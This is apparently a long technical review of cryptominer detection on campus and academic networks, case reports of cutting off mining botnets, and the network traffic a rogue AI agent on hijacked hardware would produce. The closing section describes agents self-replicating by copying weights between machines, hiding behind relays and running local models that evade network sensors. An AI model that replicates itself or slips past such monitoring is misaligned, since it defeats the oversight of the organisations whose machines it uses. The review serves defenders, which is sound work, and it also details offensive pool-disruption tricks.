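A retrained model introduced on 13 July 2023 raised MineShark's alarm rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, although the model's false positive rate in offline tests was only 0.1%. The update also tripled the number of pool addresses MineShark found. The extra alarms were manageable because one processor core can sort more than 500,000 false alarms a day. A team checking alarms by hand would probably have had to reject the update, even though it found more miners.

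Mining on the live network also differed from the laboratory recordings. The gaps between packets resembled those of ordinary mining, but the packet sizes were closer to those of the proxied recordings. When Xi and colleagues added samples from the campus to the test data, the laboratory-trained model's recall fell from 98.9% to 82.3%. Training on the new samples raised recall to 93.3%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. The laboratory-trained model's recall on live traffic may be even lower than 82.3%, because the new samples came only from miners that MineShark had found.

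### Ten months on a campus network

From March to December 2023, MineShark found 105 pool addresses before the commercial detection systems on the same network blocked them. Because MineShark had no permission to change the shared blocklist, Xi and colleagues could measure its lead by counting the days from its first detection of an address until connections to that address stopped getting through.

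MineShark's average lead was five days for unencrypted mining and nineteen days for encrypted mining. The lead was probably longer for encrypted mining because certificates exposed few of the pools that received encrypted traffic. The comparison slightly favours MineShark because it uses the date MineShark detected an address and the date the address was blocked. If a commercial system raised an alert several days before anyone updated the blocklist, those days count towards MineShark's lead.

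The other systems never blocked 13 of the addresses. Miners used these for a median of 26 days and up to 98 days, mostly over encrypted connections, and then apparently abandoned them.

Xi and colleagues also checked when VirusTotal had linked each address to mining.

| VirusTotal's link to mining | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Before MineShark found the address | 28.4% |
| After MineShark found it | 33.3% |
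| None by the time the paper was submitted | 38.3% |

A defender who relied on VirusTotal would therefore have missed most of these addresses when MineShark first found them. VirusTotal's summary ratings were even less useful. They listed 24 of the addresses as clean, although VirusTotal's own records linked 12 of those to mining, for example through old domain names containing "xmr" or "pool".

### Why the 105 addresses don't measure recall

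Xi and colleagues report that MineShark found all 105 addresses before the commercial systems did, but the set-up guaranteed this. Once a commercial system blocked a pool, miners could no longer hold a connection to it, so MineShark had no mining traffic to analyse. The 105 addresses therefore exclude any pools the commercial systems blocked first, however many there were. The deployment is good evidence that MineShark can find pools that commercial systems miss or block late, but it can't show which system finds more pools overall.

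Recall on the live network is also unknown, because nobody knows how many miners escaped every system. Researchers could estimate it by running miners on the network without telling the detector's operators and counting how many the operators find.

Encrypted connections made up 17.6% of the mining connections that MineShark recorded, but the selection also affects this figure. Payload inspection catches unencrypted miners more easily, so early blocking probably removed more of them from the count and raised the recorded share of encrypted connections. Encrypted miners that MineShark missed would lower it, so the real share could be higher or lower.

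The 105 addresses also can't be counted as 105 attacks, because a student mining in a dormitory would connect to a pool in the same way as malware on a university server. Xi and colleagues don't say how many of the miners were running without permission.

### Flow records on the Czech academic network

Plný (2022) built a miner detector for CESNET, which runs the Czech Republic's national academic network and has several 100 Gbps links. The detector, described in the bachelor's thesis *Crypto-currency miner detection from extended IP flow data*, works from flow records instead of individual packets. Besides the usual totals, CESNET's records include the first 100 bytes of content in each direction, the sizes and directions of the first 30 packets, and the server name from the start of a TLS connection.

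The detector first searches the 100-byte samples for Stratum text and reports a miner if it finds any. If it finds none, a random forest uses eleven statistics, such as average packet length and the time between packets, to estimate the probability of mining. If the record contains a server name, the detector also checks it for mining terms and coin abbreviations and combines the result with the random forest's estimate.

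Plný set the thresholds to keep false alarms as rare as possible, because administrators might stop reading the alerts if too many were wrong. A record without Stratum text or a server name counts as mining only if the random forest gives it a score of at least 0.997 out of 1. The detector also ignores records with seven or fewer packets in either direction.

Plný tested the detector on traffic that CESNET had recorded between December 2021 and February 2022.

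| Evidence behind the decision | Mining records caught | Mining records missed | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum text | 466,558 | Passed to the other tests | 0 |
| Server name and traffic statistics | 137 | 1,153 | 57 |
| Traffic statistics alone | 53,126 | 62,509 | 80 |

The detector caught 89.1% of the mining records and wrongly flagged only 0.014% of the others. But readable Stratum text accounted for about nine tenths of the mining records it caught. It caught only 46% of the mining records without such text. If more miners switched to TLS, its overall recall would probably fall towards 46%. Even that figure may be too high, because Plný trained the model and set the thresholds on some of the same data.

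CESNET began using the detector on 1 April 2022. By early May it had produced almost 100,000 alerts, and Plný knew of only one false positive, though others may have gone unnoticed. Most of the alerts came from Stratum text, and about 300 came from the combination of server names and traffic statistics. The random forest alone produced no alerts at first because its threshold was set to 1.0, which no record reached.

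The number of alerts is also a poor measure of the number of miners. CESNET's equipment splits a long connection into several flow records, and the detector sends an alert after every five records. If the equipment started a new record every five minutes, a miner that ran all day would cause about 58 alerts a day, and fewer than 60 such miners could produce 100,000 alerts in a month.

### Adding regular timing

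Plný and two colleagues developed this work into a system called DeCrypto. A later extension by Koumar, Plný and Čejka (2023), in *Enhancing DeCrypto*, looks for regular patterns over a longer period than a single flow record covers. It works as follows:

1. It collects the flow records between a client and a service over 30 minutes.
2. If there are at least ten records, it checks for a repeating cycle with a Lomb-Scargle periodogram, a statistical method for finding cycles in unevenly timed measurements.
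3. If it finds a cycle, an XGBoost classifier estimates the probability of mining from 43 statistics about the cycle, the packet and byte counts, and the timing.
4. An average probability above 90% marks the traffic as mining, and one below 10% marks it as harmless. DeCrypto's original tests decide the cases in between.

Koumar and colleagues ran each setting 100 times before choosing 30 minutes, because random variation between runs could make a poor setting look good.

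The evaluation part of *CESNET-MINER22* (2022), a public dataset from CESNET's network, contains 1,075,576 flow records. In a test on these records, the combined system reduced the number of missed mining records from 61,300 to 29,543, which raised recall from about 84% to 92.5%. It raised false alarms on only 6 of the 682,999 harmless records.

These figures are for recorded traffic and depend on how the researchers labeled it as mining or harmless. Plný collected the mining examples from connections to known pools whose addresses a script checked daily by active probing. The harmless examples came from one part of CESNET's network, and Plný later relabeled about 800 of them as mining because their server names indicated mining pools. The 92.5% recall therefore applies to miners that use known pools. Recall could be lower for miners that use private pools or mining proxies, especially if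 their software behaves differently.

DeCrypto limits false alarms with strict thresholds so that people can read its alerts, but it misses some miners as a result. MineShark's classifier can raise many more alarms because software checks them before a person sees them. MineShark is better suited to finding disguised or encrypted miners, but it needs a copy of every packet and permission to probe outside servers. Plný decided against probing the destination of every flow because it would be slow, could get CESNET's machines blocked as scanners, and raises ethical questions.

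### Privacy

A gateway detector has to monitor everyone on the network to find a few miners. Xi and colleagues obtained approval from the university's IT centre and its ethics review board, and the IT centre managed the monitoring server. The server worked on a copy of the traffic, so a fault in MineShark couldn't interrupt anyone's connection.

For most traffic, MineShark extracted only packet sizes and times, and newer data soon overwrote these in memory. It searched the content of up to twenty packets from each suspicious connection, and people could read packets only if the search found a match. For each match, the server kept 100 packets so that the university's security staff could verify the result. After six weeks, it deleted the size and timing data it had saved for retraining.

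Limiting the search to twenty packets per connection makes it less intrusive, but it still affects many people who aren't mining. With about 100,000 suspicious connections a day, the software could search up to two million packets daily, nearly all of them harmless.

The researchers also couldn't easily identify users, because the university's equipment replaced internal addresses with shared public ones before MineShark received the traffic. Someone with the records of these address changes can reverse them, and must do so to find an infected machine. Users' privacy therefore depends on keeping those records from the people who study the traffic.

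CESNET's method doesn't need full packets, but its records include some content from every unencrypted connection. The first 100 bytes of a web request can include the page's address, and TLS server names show which sites people visit. Before publishing the data, Plný removed the content samples and replaced IP addresses with hashes. Hashing is weak protection unless it includes a secret value, because a computer can hash all 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses and look for matches.

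An organisation could see more by decrypting and inspecting its users' traffic at a proxy. Koumar and colleagues consider this technically impossible on internet providers' fast networks and warn about its effect on privacy. Their timing method needs only ordinary flow records, without content or server names. In its best run with 30-minute periods, it reached 87.5% recall and 96.1% precision without DeCrypto's other tests. Mining was common in that evaluation, so precision would be much lower on a network where miners are rare.

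## Case reports of mining operations that were cut off

After a detector flags a miner, someone still has to cut it off, which can be done at four main points between the infected machine and the attacker's earnings.

| Where to intervene | Who has to act | How fast | How the operator recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's firewall | The victim's administrators | At once, if they know the address | A backup pool or relay, or other victims |
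| Wallet at the pool | The pool's staff | Days to weeks after a report | A new wallet or another pool |
| Attacker's server | The hosting company or domain registrar | Days, or never | A new server or domain |
| Proxy's access to the pool | The pool's automatic rules | Seconds, according to Akamai | Waiting out the ban, or changing the proxy's address or pool |

### Firewalls and built-in fallbacks

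A firewall rule is the only one of these measures a victim can take alone. It protects only the victim's network, while the attacker keeps earning from other infected networks. It also leaves the malware in place, and some malware can switch to a second route to the pool.

*Fake Installers to Monero* (Chan, 2026), written for the security company Elastic, describes an operation that has infected computers through fake software installers since at least late 2023. Elastic calls it REF1695. One of its miners is configured with the public pool MoneroOcean and a second address for a proxy or fallback, so it could still connect to the second address if only MoneroOcean were blocked.

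Another REF1695 miner downloads its pool and wallet addresses from a website, so the operator can change both by editing one file. If the miner can't reach the website, it uses settings stored in its own code. A defender who blocks the website but not the pool in those stored settings won't stop the mining.

Stantinko is an older botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control). According to CoinGeek's *Botnet Uses YouTube to Mine Monero*, which reports on research by the security company ESET, its miner read the IP addresses of its proxies from the description of a YouTube video. The operator could replace a blocked proxy by editing the description, and few organisations would block YouTube to prevent this.

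These are features that researchers found in the malware. They don't show how often a miner switched after a real block.

### Wallet bans and server takedowns

Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, published in January 2018, reported that the Smominru botnet had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of them probably servers. The botnet had mined about 8,900 XMR and was earning another 24 XMR a day, then worth about $8,500.

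Proofpoint asked the pool minexmr to ban the botnet's wallet address, and minexmr acted after several days. Proofpoint also reported the control servers to their hosting company, SharkTech, which never replied. It worked with abuse.ch and the Shadowserver Foundation, which track malicious infrastructure, to direct part of the botnet's traffic to a sinkhole.

The ban worked for only about a day. Proofpoint's list of wallet addresses shows the old address in use until 13 January 2018 and a new one in use at the same pool after 14 January. The operators also registered new domains, two of which contained the numbers 0115 and 0116. These look like dates and would fit a hurried rebuild that week.

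The botnet returned at about two thirds of its previous speed. The sinkhole probably explains the loss better than the ban does, because the operators could send a new wallet address only to machines they still controlled. If so, the sinkhole also cost them more than the ban. They lost about $8,500 from a day without income, but about $2,800 every day from losing a third of the botnet, until they replaced it.

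Freebuf was the most profitable campaign in the 2019 malware study described earlier. The researchers reported its wallets in September 2018, and the pool minexmr banned two of them in October. Machines at 5,352 IP addresses had been mining for one wallet and machines at 8,099 for the other. The operator responded to the bans by moving to ppxmr, a pool the campaign had used before.

Freebuf's payments then fell to almost nothing, but the ban may not have been the main reason. Monero changed its hash function on 18 October 2018, and miners without an update could no longer produce valid shares. Minexmr also banned a wallet belonging to a smaller campaign, USA-138, but the campaign moved to another pool and kept earning after the hash function changed.

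Monero made three such changes between April 2018 and March 2019. Only 27.6% of the study's 2,235 Monero campaigns remained active after the first, 10.7% after the second and 3.5% after the third. Some campaigns would have ended anyway, and the data stops a few weeks after the last change, which left attackers little time to update. The changes didn't necessarily help victims, because an outdated miner can keep using the processor without earning anything.

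The researchers found that some pools refused to ban wallets even when they received evidence from malware. The operators of minexmr cooperated, but they banned only wallets with many connections. A botnet behind a mining proxy could easily escape that rule.

### How Akamai got a proxy banned

A proxy also creates a single point of failure. If a thousand infected machines connect directly to a pool, each from its own IP address, the pool can block one machine for submitting invalid shares while the other 999 keep mining. If they connect through a proxy, they all reach the pool from the proxy's address, so blocking that address over one machine's invalid shares stops all of them.

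Pools ban miners that submit too many invalid shares because checking shares is one of a pool's heaviest tasks, and a flood of invalid ones could overload it. Akamai's researchers connected to an attacker's proxy as if they were one of its victims. They submitted invalid shares that could pass the proxy's checks until the upstream pool, Nanopool, banned the proxy.

The proxy's hash rate fell to zero from 3.3 million guesses a second, about as many as 560 of the 16-core servers in the earlier examples would make. Akamai estimates the lost income at $26,000 a year and says that the income of the whole campaign, which used several proxies, fell from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000.

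These figures come from Akamai's test of its own tool, and the annual amounts may exaggerate the damage. Bans for invalid shares are usually temporary, and Akamai doesn't say how long this one lasted. The proxy earned about $3 an hour, so a one-day ban would cost the attacker $72, and the loss would reach $26,000 only if the proxy stayed offline for a year.

The campaign's total also fell by about $12,000 more than the banned proxy had been earning. Akamai calculated the $50,000 figure when it first documented the campaign, so some of the decline may have happened before the test.

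Akamai argues that recovery is difficult for an attacker because it means modifying the entire botnet. This is reasonable if the wallet address is built into the malware, but less convincing if the miners connect through a proxy, because the operator can change the proxy's connection to the pool without touching the victims' machines.

For campaigns without a proxy, Akamai used a pool rule that bans a wallet for one hour if it has more than 1,000 workers (miners connected to the account). Akamai triggered the rule by flooding an attacker's MoneroOcean account with logins. The campaign had been making 22,000 guesses a second, about as many as four of the 16-core servers. Its mining stopped, then recovered after the logins ended.

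### Legal and collateral risks

Both of Akamai's methods send false data to a pool that may not have agreed to the test. Akamai says the methods don't disrupt the pool's legitimate business, but also says that invalid shares use a lot of the pool's resources. A few researchers may do no noticeable harm, but if many defenders did this at once, the pool would have to handle the load.

The law varies by country, but computer misuse laws often forbid deliberately disrupting someone else's system, and a defender can't assume an exception for systems that criminals use. The proxy might also be running on another victim's hijacked server. Akamai's account doesn't cover these questions.

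A mistake could also cut off an honest miner. The 2022 internet scan found many unadvertised pools and proxies with no clear link to crime, and the same methods would work on them. Akamai says a legitimate miner can recover quickly by changing its IP address or wallet. This is easy enough for someone with one machine, but a company with hundreds of machines behind a proxy could lose hours of income before it found the cause.

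Asking the pool to act is slower, but its staff can check the account first. They can see how many IP addresses are mining for a wallet, which helped some pools decide how to respond to the reports from the 2019 study.

Stopping the mining doesn't remove the malware from the victim's machine. In Akamai's laboratory demonstration, the victim's processor use dropped from 100% to zero when the mining stopped. The drop frees the processor for the owner, but it also removes the most obvious sign that the machine is still infected.

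### Pool records as evidence

Many public pools let anyone look up a wallet address and see its hash rate, workers and payments. Monero's blockchain hides this information, so the pool may be the only public source for it. In 2018, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, searched eight pools for 2,341 addresses to find out how much had been mined by malware. The pool records were also useful because they excluded money the wallets received from other sources.

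Chan used the same kind of records to follow four of REF1695's wallets.

| Wallet | Active workers | Estimated XMR per day | Total XMR paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0172 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0200 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0057 | 11.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0036 | 9.76 |
| Total | 14 | 0.0465 | 27.88 |

The 27.88 XMR was worth about $9,392 when Elastic published the report in March 2026. That total is a minimum because the report's list of malware settings contains a Monero wallet that isn't among the four.

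Wallet 4 probably earned much more per day in the past. At its current rate, it would have needed more than seven years to earn its 9.76 XMR, but the earliest malware that Elastic links to the operation dates from November 2023.

The number of workers is not a reliable count of victims. At the network hash rate of May 2026, wallet 2's daily income corresponds to about 300,000 guesses a second, or an average of 100,000 for each of its three workers. The fastest machine on MiningBoard's list with an ordinary processor makes 92,000, and most victims of a fake installer have slower computers. Some of the workers are therefore probably groups of machines that share a name or a proxy.

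Worker names can also connect wallets that otherwise look unrelated, which helps defenders avoid underestimating the size of an operation. Check Point Research's *De Anonymizing Monero Mining Operation* linked 17 wallets at Nanopool partly because the same three-digit worker names appeared in different accounts. Together, the wallets had a maximum hash rate of 592,000 guesses a second and earned about 37.4 XMR a month.

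Pool records can mislead an investigator who looks up the wrong wallet. Darktrace's *From Dormant to Dangerous P2Pinfect Evolves to Deploy New Ransomware and Cryptominer* examined a botnet whose wallet had received about 71 XMR, or £9,660. The pool listed only one worker, which earned around £15 a month. At that rate, earning the total would have taken more than fifty years. Darktrace then checked the traffic and found the miner connecting to a different pool, c3pool, where the wallet had no recent activity. The company suspects the miner's settings were a decoy and the money was going to another wallet.

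Some attackers now earn cryptocurrency in ways that leave no comparable record. Darktrace's *Obfuscation Overdrive Next Gen Cryptojacking with Layers* describes malware that collects private tokens by sending regular "heartbeat" messages to a service instead of mining. Darktrace found no easy way to tell how much the attacker had made.

Collecting evidence also conflicts with cutting off the operator's income. A wallet ban can push the operator to an unknown wallet or a private pool, where investigators can no longer follow the earnings, but victims pay for more electricity each day the ban is delayed.

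### Why a miner may go quiet

A drop in mining after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention worked. REF1695's custom loader checks every second for 35 analysis and monitoring programs, including Windows Task Manager, and stops the miner if it finds one running. An administrator who opens Task Manager after adding a firewall rule would see normal processor use whether or not the rule had worked.

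Other miners stop on a schedule. The Hacker News reports that malware analysed by the security company Trellix removes itself if it starts after 23 December 2025. Its mining activity jumped on 8 December. A defender who blocked its pool just before Christmas could easily have mistaken the attacker's planned shutdown for an effect of the block.

Published cases are also a biased sample. Security companies choose which cases to write about, and a successful disruption makes a better article than a failed one. Operations that nobody detected are missing, and attackers with private pools are harder to study.

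The cases show that a ban or a sinkhole can interrupt an operation, but not how often this works or how long the interruption usually lasts. To find out, researchers would have to record every attempt, including the failures, and follow the attackers' hash rates for months afterwards.

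## What an AI agent on stolen hardware would send and receive

A defender can stop a miner's earnings by cutting it off from its pool or proxy. An AI agent relies on a language model to choose its actions and needs no pool. Whether a defender can stop the agent by blocking its connections depends on where the model runs.

The model can run on the stolen machine itself, which then needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software to run them. Or the machine can run only a small agent program that sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere, often by a commercial provider. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, notes that such a program can be a script of a few dozen lines. The program usually needs an account key, which the provider uses to identify whom to bill.

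| Phase | Model on the stolen machine | Model hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Weights and software come in, often tens of gigabytes, from a public model host or another machine | The agent program and account key come in, possibly only kilobytes |
| Operation | No outside traffic for the model itself | Requests go out and responses come back, up to megabytes per task, to a provider or relay |
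| Spread | Weights and software go to each new machine | The agent program and key go to each new machine |

In both arrangements, the agent's tasks can add traffic of their own, such as web searches, emails or logins to other machines.

If a firewall blocks access to the hosted model, the agent stops at its next decision. A local model keeps running without a connection because its weights stay usable, unlike a miner's job, which goes stale within minutes.

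*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mixture of the two, in which hijacked machines with graphics processors run the model for hijacked machines without them. The operator depends less on a commercial provider, but the machines without graphics processors again need a server, like miners behind a proxy.

### The size of the download

The size of a model's weights follows from the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) and the number of bits that store each one:

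size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 GB. A 1 Gbit/s connection carries 125 MB a second, so downloading the model takes 280 seconds. The example miner, at 1.6 MB a day, would need about 60 years to transfer as much.

The largest models are much bigger. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* lists the official copy on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, at about 1.56 TB. The extra 11% is probably scaling factors, which 4-bit formats store alongside the parameters, and parts of the model that use more bits.

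| Parameters | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Equivalent miner traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, 4 bits | 13.5 GB (calculated) | 108 seconds | 11 seconds | 23 years |
| 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB (calculated) | 280 seconds | 28 seconds | 60 years |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.56 TB (published) | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2,700 years |

The times are calculations for a connection running at full speed. A busy host or a slow disk would make them longer.

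Few stolen machines could run Kimi K3, the largest download at 1.56 TB. The model uses only part of its parameters for each word it produces, but the system has to store all of them, which would take at least 17 graphics processors with 96 GB of memory each. A 35 GB model fits on one of these processors, so an intruder with a single hijacked server would have to choose a model closer to that size.

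### Where the download would stand out

A download of model weights from a public host should look like any other large download. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings made to model AI traffic, in which an ordinary file download moved data very quickly with almost no upload. The destination wouldn't identify an agent either, because researchers, companies and hobbyists download models from the same sites.

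The download is easier to notice if it's unusual for the machine. A database server that mostly answers requests from its own network has no obvious reason to fetch 35 GB from a model host, and flow records are enough to detect such a download. The same record would look normal on a cluster where staff test new models every week.

Measuring the total received from each destination over several weeks can catch a slow download that a rule based only on speed would miss. Even spread evenly over 30 days, a 35 GB download would be almost 1.2 GB a day, more than 700 times the miner's daily traffic.

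Some machines already have a model, so an intruder who takes over a company's AI server, or a laptop with a program for running local models, may not need to download anything.

Canale and Soulis note that local models produce no outside traffic, so after setup a network sensor has little to detect. Unlike a miner, an agent with a local model doesn't have to exchange a fixed set of messages with a server. Its tasks will probably produce some traffic, because an agent that never contacted anyone would be of little use to its operator. But one agent might send email while another searches the web, and a defender can't write one rule for both.

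### How much text a hosted model needs

An agent that uses a hosted model produces steadier network evidence, because it has to contact the model before every decision. The requests can be long, since the agent program typically resends the task history each time, including its instructions, descriptions of its tools and the results so far.

*TokenCast* (2026), a study of how to forecast agents' use of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), describes an extreme example in which an agent had to answer a question about long documents and save the answer in a file. The file already existed, so the agent's first attempt to create it failed, and the task took six calls to the model. Each call included about 130,000 tokens of input, and input made up 785,146 of the task's 787,465 tokens.

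Repeated input is common in less extreme cases too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used, on average, 3,500 times as many tokens as were used in single-round reasoning tasks, largely because the agents sent the same context to the model repeatedly. Providers can store the context to reduce computation, but the agent may still send all of it over the network, as Bouazizi (2026) points out in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*.

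Measurements that Bouazizi analysed for a mobile-network standards group can be used to convert tokens to bytes. In the chat tests, each input token added 4.4 to 5.4 bytes to the request. Each output token added 398 to 440 bytes to a streamed response, because the service sends the text in small pieces, each in a message with its own metadata.

At those rates, the six-call task would upload 3.5 to 4.2 MB and download 0.9 to 1.0 MB, or roughly three days of the example miner's traffic. This calculation combines two studies that used different models and software, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. If the agent requested complete responses instead of a stream, the download would shrink to around 10 kB of text plus overhead.

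By the same figures, an agent receiving streamed responses has to send between 74 and 100 input tokens for every output token before it uploads more than it downloads. In the six-call task, the agent sent about 339 input tokens per output token, but an agent with a short history and long answers could easily fall below the threshold.

Bouazizi also reports direct measurements of a personal assistant agent that used a hosted model and outside tools. Over 200 turns (a turn is one task from request to reply), the agent uploaded about 176 kB and downloaded 354 kB per turn on average. It therefore downloaded twice as much as it uploaded, whereas a draft of the standards group's report had described agent traffic as mostly upload. These figures include the tools' traffic and the overhead of each connection, as well as the model's text.

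| Traffic | Upload | Download | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example miner, one day | 0.86 MB | 0.71 MB | Calculation |
| Personal assistant, one turn | 0.18 MB | 0.35 MB | Measurement |
| Six-call task | 3.5–4.2 MB | 0.9–1.0 MB | Calculation from measured rates |

Three assistant turns therefore transfer about as much data as the miner does in a day. Without artificial network delays, a turn took 11.4 seconds on average. An agent working nonstop at that pace would transfer about 4 GB a day and take almost nine days to match one 35 GB download. The measurements cover only one agent program, so others could differ considerably.

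### How the pattern differs from mining

The number of messages per minute wouldn't reliably separate an agent from a miner. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a coding agent that made 24 model requests in 15 minutes after one instruction from a person. That is an average of one every 37.5 seconds, close to the example miner's one share every 30 seconds.

Message sizes and the gaps between messages differ much more. A miner's shares are all about the same size, while an agent's requests tend to grow as its history does. In Nguyen and colleagues' recordings, streamed text came in bursts with a median gap of 10 milliseconds. They recorded only one coding-agent session, which alternated between bursts like a file download, regular exchanges and irregular activity, and they did not try to model it.

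The personal assistant also contacted 28 different destinations over the 200 turns and opened an average of 2.5 connections per turn, while a miner may stay connected to one pool for hours. MineShark ranks suspicious addresses partly by how long connections last, so an agent with many short connections would rank low. However, the tests started new sessions between runs, and an agent that kept its connections open would look somewhat more like a miner.

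### Copies between machines

A complete copy of an agent with a local model includes the weights, the application code and the software environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying all three to other machines without human supervision.

An agent can also copy model weights from another machine instead of a public host. In laboratory tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), most successful agents copied the weights directly from the machine they were already using, over an encrypted connection. Fewer downloaded them from Hugging Face. DNS alerts for model hosts would have missed the direct copies. If both machines were in the same organisation, a sensor on the organisation's internet connection would have missed them too.

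A direct copy to another organisation would be easier to notice, because the first machine has to upload the entire model. Few servers normally send 35 GB to a destination they have never contacted. The size also makes copying less reliable, and transfer timeouts were one of the usual reasons that attempts failed after starting.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a program that spread through a network of 33 virtual machines, five of which counted as having graphics processors. In the main experiments, a shared group of graphics processors outside the simulated network ran the model for every copy. In a separate test with real graphics processors, the program set up a complete copy, including the model, in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Both arrangements worked in the laboratory, but the researchers built the network to be vulnerable and didn't try to hide the traffic, so the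 success rates are weak evidence of how often a defender would notice.

### Blocklists and allowed destinations

Most organisations can block mining pools with few problems because they have no reason to contact one. Blocking Hugging Face or a major model provider, however, would interrupt the work of everyone who uses it, so a blocklist for AI traffic is most practical on machines that shouldn't be using AI.

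The list of model services would also be hard to complete. Canale and Soulis compiled 184 entries in nine categories, including the model developers' own services, companies that resell access to many models, and cloud platforms that give each customer a separate subdomain. An operator can also set up a relay under any domain, which hides the provider much as a mining proxy hides a pool. Many agents can switch to a different service through a single setting.

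Another problem with blocking IP addresses is that many providers share a content-delivery network (a company's worldwide system of servers) with unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that identified these providers from recent DNS lookups, but it had only one to five minutes to do so before the computer deleted the lookup from its temporary storage.

They also tested whether behaviour could replace a list. They ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, some of which were "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but contact a service that isn't AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The detector, which also checked the identity of the service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the five runs. It missed undeclared relays, and only about one scan in three caught an agent that was active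 intermittently. Because the test used one workstation, it is stronger evidence of what each method can miss than of how often each method misses it.

Egress control (rules on which outside destinations a machine may contact) doesn't require a complete list of AI services. The administrator lists the destinations the machine needs, such as its update and backup servers, and the firewall blocks everything else. The table compares how the two methods work, not their measured results.

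| Traffic | Blocklist | Allowed destinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a public model host | Blocks it if the host is on the list | Blocks it unless the machine needs that host |
| Requests to a well-known provider | Blocks them if the provider is on the list | Blocks them unless the machine needs that provider |
| Requests through a new relay | Misses them | Blocks them |
| Weights from another machine on the same network | Misses them | Blocks them only if the rules cover internal traffic |
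| A local model that is already running | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, but limits what it can do outside |

Allowing only necessary destinations would also block mining pools, including private pools and proxies that nobody has discovered. This approach works best on servers with a fixed job, because the list of necessary destinations for an employee's laptop would change constantly.

The main gap in blocking by domain name is a provider that the organisation already uses, because requests from the organisation's account and the intruder's go to the same domain. The organisation can close this gap by sending all model requests through its own gateway and blocking direct connections to the provider. The gateway can then reject requests with an unknown account key, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who steals a valid one.

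The provider can also look for misuse, since it receives the requests in readable form. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding identifiers in an organisation's documents. The provider would check each request for these identifiers before passing it to the model. Its tests produced no false positives. But the method would catch only an intruder who submits a marked document to a participating provider, and it wouldn't detect an agent that runs on a local model.

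### Recognising encrypted language-model traffic

Encryption hides what an agent sends to a hosted model, but not the size and timing of the messages. *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether an eavesdropper could use size and timing to find conversations about a particular topic.

1. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 hosted models.
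2. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each.
3. They recorded the encrypted responses and extracted the sizes of the messages and the gaps between them.
4. They trained three types of classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions, and kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over every level of recall and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

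McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,001 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision when the classifier found 20% of the target conversations. The evidence for this extrapolation is thin. For several models, precision fell to 10.5% when the classifier had to find half of them. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, could explain a drop of that size.

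A sample that small could show no false alarms even if the real rate were one in 800. At that rate and 20% recall, the classifier would find one target conversation among 50,000 others and raise more than 60 false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projection cautiously.

Providers can make the traffic harder to classify. In tests on GPT-4o mini, adding random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed responses.

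The study's task was also easier than a defender's, because every recording was already known to be a conversation with a particular model. The classifier did not have to pick out AI traffic from downloads, video calls and software updates.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 interactions with ten models and trained a classifier to identify the model from packet sizes, directions and timing. Its recall averaged 97.7% across the models. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was 92%. In another test, adding instructions before and after the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

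They also recorded groups of two to five agents working together on ten kinds of task, such as coding, research and contract analysis. The classifier identified the task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an intruder's agents, since a defender is unlikely to know how they coordinate.

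These are closed-world tests, in which the correct answer is always on the classifier's list and "not an AI agent" isn't an option. The researchers also assumed that the observer knows when each interaction starts and ends. All the agents in the group tests used the same small model on the researchers' own server.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that identifies AI agents from their traffic. It reached an F1 score of 0.866 at telling 50 known agents apart, and its median score stayed above 0.80 when agents it had not seen before were added. However, the researchers chose prompts that would bring out each agent's most distinctive functions. They also recorded the traffic between a user and an agent service, so the results apply to someone using an agent remotely, not to an agent running on a hijacked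 server.

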